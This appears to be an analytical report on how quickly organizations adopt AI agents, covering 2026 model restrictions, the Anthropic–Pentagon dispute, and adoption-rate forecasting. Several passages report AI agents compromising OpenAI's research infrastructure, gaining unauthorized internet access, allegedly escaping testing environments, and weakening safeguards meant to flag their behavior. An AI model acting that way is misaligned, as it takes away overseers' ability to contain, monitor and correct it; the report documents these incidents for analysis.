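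In 2026, several companies and one state agency restricted AI that already worked. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack computers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could secure their software. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

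That restriction lasted about two months and kept a working model from customers who would have paid for it. Anthropic feared harm to strangers, a motive similar to those in AI Impacts' collection of resisted technologies. The danger was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

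Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon* and said it would be "rolling out soon". Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that trusted cyber defenders got it first, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. Faisal dates the release to October 13, which would make the wait about two weeks.

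OpenAI also applied restrictions to its own laboratory. On July 20, it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, Help Net Security reports. In August, it announced a two-week pause of some training. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

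The September pause lasted 11 days and ended with new precautions. OpenAI had good reason to stop, since it had just learned that its containment didn't work. The pause may have distorted the usage data. The median researcher's spending on AI was 62% higher in October than in September, but some of that increase could be because the best models were off limits for part of September.

Some of OpenAI's leaders wanted a longer slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. At about the same time, the company published its account of how AI was speeding up its research.

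The clearest restriction by a regulator was on Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On November 11, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. Its city service continued at more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

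Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That is strong evidence that its ordinary service is safe, but an average over so many miles can obscure poor performance in rare situations. In effect, California treated freeway driving as a separate function that had failed the first test, and did not apply that judgment to the rest of Waymo's driving. By contrast, Washington's Metro switched off automatic driving on every line in 2009 because of a fault in train detection.

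| Restriction | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to a Mythos-class model | About two months | Release with safeguards |
| General access to Gemini 4 Argon | About two weeks | Planned wider release |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | New containment rules |
| Waymo on California freeways | In force from November 11 | Nothing by November 18 |

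These delays are very short compared with the decades AT&T spent using manual exchanges, but the comparison is unfair. A restriction that began in 2026 can't have lasted more than a year, and the longest ones may still be running. The companies were also holding back products they had built to sell or use, so every week of delay cost them money. A hospital or government office that has never used an agent is under much less pressure to start.

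### Anthropic, the Pentagon and Maven

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving its reliability.

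The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under a different law while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government could penalize a supplier for setting such terms.

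By Amodei's account, Claude could not yet do the whole task, so Anthropic was refusing to supply an unproven capability. Directive 3000.09 would also have required the Pentagon to test such a weapon realistically before fielding it, so the two sides were arguing mostly about who should decide when the model was ready. One company's refusal has limited power to slow a military that can buy from others, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days.

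Meanwhile, the military had greatly expanded its supervised use of the same technology. According to the official Steckler cites, AI, including Claude, had raised the number of targets Maven processed at least fiftyfold, to 5,000 a day. Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. The limit on autonomous weapons thus still allowed AI to do far more of the work that comes before an attack.

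It is harder to tell how carefully people can check targets at that speed. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day would take 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. At one minute per target, ten or eleven shifts would be enough. Either pace would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each target, so the rule is little guide to the quality of the approval. These figures don't show that the checks are poor, because "processed" may cover many targets that nobody intends to attack, and the Pentagon may have plenty of reviewers.

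Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. It also reports that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

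### What usage data miss

Usage data can miss agents' unauthorized work. An employee may use a personal account for a task the company has forbidden, and the manager who answers an official survey may not know. Agents can also act outside the environments their owners intended. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which, the state alleges, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments. A count of delegated tasks would not include what agents did after any such escape.

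Records of permission can be misleading too. A person who clicks "approve" without reading looks the same in a log as one who checks every line. Monitoring software can fail unnoticed, or the agent can interfere with it. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior.

Unreported use and careless approval would both make agents' real autonomy greater than measured. Other errors make autonomy look greater than it is. Running time includes wasted work, usage targets encourage people to start agents they don't need, and a business can report that it uses AI after a single trial.

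Companies could measure the quality of supervision directly by recording how long people look at a request before approving it, or by putting harmless faults into agents' work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Usage data doesn't distinguish a reviewer who catches 95 faults in 100 from one who catches five, because both count as a human in the loop.

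## Using the record to forecast deployment of AI agents

People who agree about what AI agents can do today still disagree by decades about when organizations will use them for most of the work they could do. Some expect agents to spread only as fast as organizations can change. Others expect capable agents to help remove obstacles to their own adoption. Both groups cite history, so some of their claims can be tested against the record of unused automation.

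### The case for slow diffusion

The fullest statement of the slow view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish four steps: inventing AI methods, turning them into products, deciding to adopt the products, and changing firms, habits and laws to make full use of them. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first step, so they expect large economic effects to take decades. They call this their median expectation and don't attach probabilities to it.

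Their main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came after factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. IMF (2025) gives a similar account of steam, citing Nicholas Crafts's finding that its benefits came only after 1830, partly because the industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy. Both histories fit the theory that some changes raise productivity only when made together, though national figures don't show how long a typical factory took to benefit.

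Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users to measure adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, or an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. These figures predate the agents that now run for hours at AI companies, but the difference between having access to a tool and relying on it still matters.

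Some of their evidence for safety-related delay shows instead that the machines were poor. For example, they describe a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, that seemed accurate in internal evaluations but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A hospital would have been right to refuse this tool under the first of the three tests, and the hospitals that used it adopted it too soon.

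In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the central disputed claim that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind's chief now says a form of recursive self-improvement has contributed to some of the laboratory's progress. AI that speeds up research under human direction falls well short of what forecasts of rapid deployment require, but it makes the footnote more important than it was in 2025.

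### The case for fast diffusion

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that would join a company like a new employee, use the same software and messaging as everyone else, and work alone on a project for weeks. He thinks companies have to do a lot of tedious work to get value from weaker models, but would need to do far less for an agent like this. Companies already have accounts, managers and training for new staff, so the idea is plausible for office work.

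Aschenbrenner also expects AI to automate AI research, after which automated engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks" to automating everything else. But he accepts that regulation or society's choices could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law. That is a large concession, because engineers, human or AI, cannot grant medical licenses or change who pays for malpractice.

Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, is more cautious about adoption. Open Philanthropy's published summary gives a median of three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. By "readily", Davidson means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritized them. The estimate therefore covers what organizations could automate, whether or not they would choose to.

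Davidson says his measures of economic impact leave out various possible delays. He suggests that more advanced AI might face shorter delays, but doesn't present this as a finding. He also describes the opposite case, in which regulation and safety concerns hold back very capable AI for decades. His model includes physical limits too, so with existing machines, buildings and technology, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labor would raise output only about fourfold.

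### Where the two sides disagree

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, separates three dates that people often confuse: when a capability first exists, when organizations build it into their work, and when it begins to have large effects on productivity, jobs or security. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

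In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions, so the later date was not meant to include time for deployment. In their review, Sarma and colleagues mistakenly write that it requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 69-year gap is mostly an effect of wording, which the review discusses elsewhere, so it is a poor basis for estimating how long obstacles to adoption will delay AI.

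Data on how fast AI has spread can support either side. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 700 million weekly users and concludes that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. It adds that usage is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to the comparison with computers, because a computer cost far more and its owner may have used it for many more hours. Kapoor and Davidson both belonged to the safety report's writing group, so the two sides probably disagree despite knowing each other's evidence.

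Sarma and colleagues also cite a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, although the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. But the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

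### Radiologists and driverless cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The five years ended in 2021, but American residency programs offered a record number of radiology places in 2025, and radiologists still read scans, often with help from AI.

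Hinton had predicted what programs would be able to do, but his advice was about jobs. Within about a year, programs could match radiologists at spotting certain conditions in test images. But each program usually looked for only one or a few conditions, and many did worse on scans from other hospitals. A radiologist looks for anything abnormal, compares the scan with the patient's history, and discusses it with other doctors. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

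Regulators, insurers and fear of malpractice suits may also have slowed the use of these programs. But a program that finds one condition can't replace a radiologist even if nobody objects to it, so the growing number of radiologists is weak evidence that these obstacles had a large effect.

Forecasts about driverless cars are easier to judge, because some were about first use and others about widespread use. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. In October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline, Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a service with no safety driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area. In September 2016 John Zimmer, Lyft's president, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but in 2021 they provided almost none.

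The law explains little of this delay. Waymo could work in Arizona, which had welcomed driverless cars and had few legal obstacles, but it still needed until 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better explanation, which is that a car has to learn partly on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, while a chess program can learn by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers could expand each trial only as far as the previous one had shown to be safe, and the process took more than two decades. The need for safe trials slowed the development of the capability rather than the use of a finished machine. The same constraint should slow agents that have to learn from real patients or customers more than agents that write code, which a computer can run and test.

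Recent forecasts of AI capability have been too slow as well as too fast, so it would be a mistake to respond to these errors by moving every predicted date later. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at everything moved 13 years closer. A forecaster who blames Hinton's error on brakes on adoption would expect slow adoption even of agents that can do a whole job, and the radiology record doesn't justify that.

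### Which brakes carry over to agents

AT&T had to replace its customers' telephones and rebuild its exchanges, but most offices already have the computers an agent needs. In the earlier telephone company example, automating everything cost $240,000, and the company had to sell 50,000 units to recover it. At a tenth of that one-time cost, 5,000 units would be enough, and many smaller companies could afford to automate. An agent that takes over a whole job also avoids the mismatch that made it unprofitable to automate switching alone.

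Agents can help with the reorganization too, by documenting procedures, connecting databases and training staff. However, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organizations leave much of what they know unwritten, so each one may have to teach its agents separately. An agent can also draft a plan for which department gives up staff or budget, but somebody with authority has to impose it.

Doctrine remains an obstacle for AI agents wherever a rule requires a person's approval. An agent could prepare the evidence for a Pentagon weapons review or run simulated tests, but three senior officials would still have to agree. For ordinary office work, companies often set these rules themselves, and a manager may be able to change one in an afternoon.

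Better agents make fewer mistakes, but the same people are still responsible for those mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as reasons why doctors won't simply hand their decisions to a chatbot. Enough improvement could still outweigh the blame, as in the earlier example of blame asymmetry, where the decision-maker would accept a machine whose error rate was about a third of the human rate. History is a poor guide to how much liability will delay agents, because officials rarely gave liability as a reason for refusing older machines.

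Doubts about reliability are likely to last longest where checking agents' work is expensive. Agents can check one another's work, but this helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 2% of tasks and a second agent catches 90% of the errors, leaving 0.2%. If the second agent instead misses half of the errors because it makes the same mistakes, and catches 90% of the rest, the rate is 1.1%, more than five times as high. A company that assumed the two agents' errors were independent might stop using human reviewers too early.

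Norms should matter most where people can see the agent. Patients may object to an AI therapist, and governments to an autonomous weapon, but few customers care how a company reconciles its accounts. That could change if many people lose their jobs to agents. Sarma and colleagues list labor opposition and campaigns to pause AI development among the reasons to expect slow diffusion.

Organizational culture may slow the adoption of agents less than it slowed that of older machines, because employees can start using agents without waiting for their leaders. A lawyer can rent an agent for a month, whereas a squadron couldn't buy its own drone. The same lawyer may oppose an agent that would let the firm employ fewer lawyers, but a new firm with no established staff to object could use it to compete for the old firm's clients.

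### AI companies, hospitals and armed forces

Fewer people have to agree when an AI company deploys its own agents internally than in any other kind of deployment. The company owns the model and controls the work, and its managers fall behind their rivals if they wait. Heavy use at OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore good evidence of what agents can do but poor evidence of how soon hospitals will use them. Sarma and colleagues describe a possible future in which capabilities rise quickly inside AI laboratories while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Some people find this especially worrying because outsiders would know little about what the laboratories had.

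In medicine, a regulator, an insurer and a hospital may each have to approve a new tool. Suppose each has a 25% chance of approving it in any year. If only one approval were needed, the chance of getting it within three years would be 58%. If all three were needed but the bodies could decide at the same time, the chance would be 19%. If each body began its review only after the previous one had approved, and each review took at least a year, the chance would be under 2%. An agent that sped up all the paperwork might help, but letting the three bodies decide at the same time would probably help more.

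Armed forces also have several offices that can stop a weapon, as LOCAAS and Replicator showed. But a war can lead all of them to approve one at the same time, and secrecy may keep outsiders from learning about its first use until much later.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to affect the job market slowly, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. So slow adoption in hospitals or law firms is no reason to expect slow growth in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

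### From a yearly rate to a forecast

If an organization's hazard rate, or yearly chance of adopting, is h and stays constant, its chance of adopting within t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

If an organization that hasn't yet adopted has a 10% chance of doing so each year, its chance of going three years without adopting is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That leaves about a 27% chance that it adopts within three years. The table compares this with a yearly rate of 25%, and with the chances for a group of ten organizations that decide independently.

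| Outcome within three years | Rate of 10% a year | Rate of 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One particular organization adopts | 27% | 58% |
| At least one of ten adopts | 96% | Over 99% |
| At least five of ten adopt | 11% | 79% |

At the lower rate, a forecaster should be almost certain that at least one of the ten organizations will use the agent within three years, and equally certain that most won't. In a large group with the same rate, half would adopt the agent in six to seven years. The right forecast depends on the question, since first use may be enough to create a security risk, while effects on employment depend on widespread use.

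Nobody has measured these rates for AI agents, but earlier figures give a rough idea of what is normal. The share of Bell telephones without dial service fell from 68% to 40% during the 1930s, or about 5% a year. After 1950, New York lost about 9% of its elevator operators each year. In the European Union, the number of businesses not using AI fell by about 7.5% in the year to 2025. These figures describe telephones, jobs and any use of AI, so none is a hazard rate for letting an agent work alone. But they suggest that 25% a year would be fast for a whole industry.

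The 96% in the table is too high if the organizations depend on a shared rule. Suppose ten hospitals need permission from the same regulator, which has a 10% chance of granting it each year, and all ten adopt the agent as soon as they get it. The chance that at least one hospital adopts within three years falls from 96% to 27%, but the chance that at least five do rises from 11% to 27%. On average, 2.7 hospitals adopt in both cases, but with a shared rule either all ten adopt or none do.

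Uncertainty about the rate also makes first use less certain. If a forecaster thinks the rate for all ten organizations is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one adopts within three years falls from 96% to 73%. At a rate of 2%, it is more likely than not that none will.

### When a delay ends suddenly

Agents keep improving while an organization waits, so the amount of unused capability can grow. If the obstacle then disappears, the organization can use several years of improvement at once. AT&T had to manufacture and install its switches, but a company can rent an agent the same day.

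Aschenbrenner thinks companies will still be integrating earlier models into their work when an agent arrives that needs much less integration. He expects the economic value of AI to jump at that point, in what he calls a "sonic boom", because companies would go from partial use of a weak model to wide use of a strong one.

Cheaper checking could end many delays at once if organizations are alike. In the example of blame asymmetry, the decision-maker gained from using the machine once checking cost less than $12 per task. If a thousand companies all had that threshold, they would all have reason to use the machine when the cost fell from $13 to $11. If their thresholds were spread evenly between $2 and $22, only about 100 more would have reason to use it after the same fall. Companies that work under the same insurance terms, or buy the same checking software, are more likely to start using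 the machine at about the same time.

A war can end a delay in adoption, as it did for drones in Ukraine. A strike can too, but only if the replacement already works, which it did not during New York's 1936 elevator strike. If employees went on strike and agents could already do most of their work, managers might switch to agents within days and see little reason to switch back.

Competition can end a delay without any change in the rules. A firm that refuses a useful agent gives up some savings, but once a rival uses the agent to cut prices, the firm also starts to lose customers. AT&T, as a regulated monopoly, faced little of this pressure.

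Limited computing power could make the release less sudden. In Davidson's example, AI can do half of all cognitive tasks, but there are only enough computers to run one copy, so it could not replace the people who do those tasks. A rush of customers could create a milder shortage and drive up prices.

Organizations that adopt agents in a hurry have little experience supervising them. If many of them rent the same model, they may all hit the same fault at about the same time. Gradual adoption would give the first users a chance to find the fault and warn the rest.

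### A procedure for adjusting a forecast

1. State the task, the organizations, the level of use and the deadline. A forecast that one bank will let an agent approve some refunds is very different from a forecast that most banks will let agents approve most refunds.
2. Estimate when agents will be able to do the whole task at a full cost that makes them worth using.
3. Choose a starting rate from similar decisions in the past, and count the delay in those cases from when the machine was good enough, not from its invention.
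4. Raise or lower the rate for differences in who must approve the agent, who answers for its mistakes and how much checking costs. Don't lower it for poor performance, which the estimate of capability already covers.
5. Make a separate forecast for any event that would affect all the organizations together, such as a new law.
6. Calculate the chances of first use and widespread use with both a low and a high rate.

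Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a particular insurer will let agents settle routine claims alone within five years. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that agents will be good enough in two years, and a 30% chance that they won't be good enough within the five. If they are good enough in two years, the insurer has three years left to adopt them. At an adoption rate of 10% a year, the chance that it does so in that time is 27%. The overall chance of adoption is therefore 70% of 27%, or 19%.

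If the forecaster learned that agents were already good enough, the forecast would rise to 41%, because the insurer would have five years to decide. If the forecaster instead learned that the rate was 25%, the forecast would rise to 40%. In this example, uncertainty about capability matters about as much as uncertainty about brakes, so studying only one would produce a poor forecast.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should rethink long timelines if agents complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, which is below that level, although the two measures may not be equivalent. Either development would be evidence mainly about capability, so it should change estimates of when agents will be good enough more than estimates of how quickly organizations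 will then adopt them.

The adoption rate should rise if insurers begin to cover agents' mistakes, a regulator approves the first agent of its kind, or audits show that human reviewers rarely find anything wrong. It should fall if a serious accident leads to new approval rules, or if organizations return to their old methods after successful trials.

A lack of adoption is also evidence, provided that the agents were good enough. Suppose ten similar organizations could have used a suitable agent for two years and none did. If each had a 10% chance of adopting it each year, the chance that none would adopt it is 12%. At 25% a year, the chance is only 0.3%. A forecaster who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 97% confident in the lower one. But if the same rule stopped all ten, they count as a single case, and the forecaster should find out when that rule might change.
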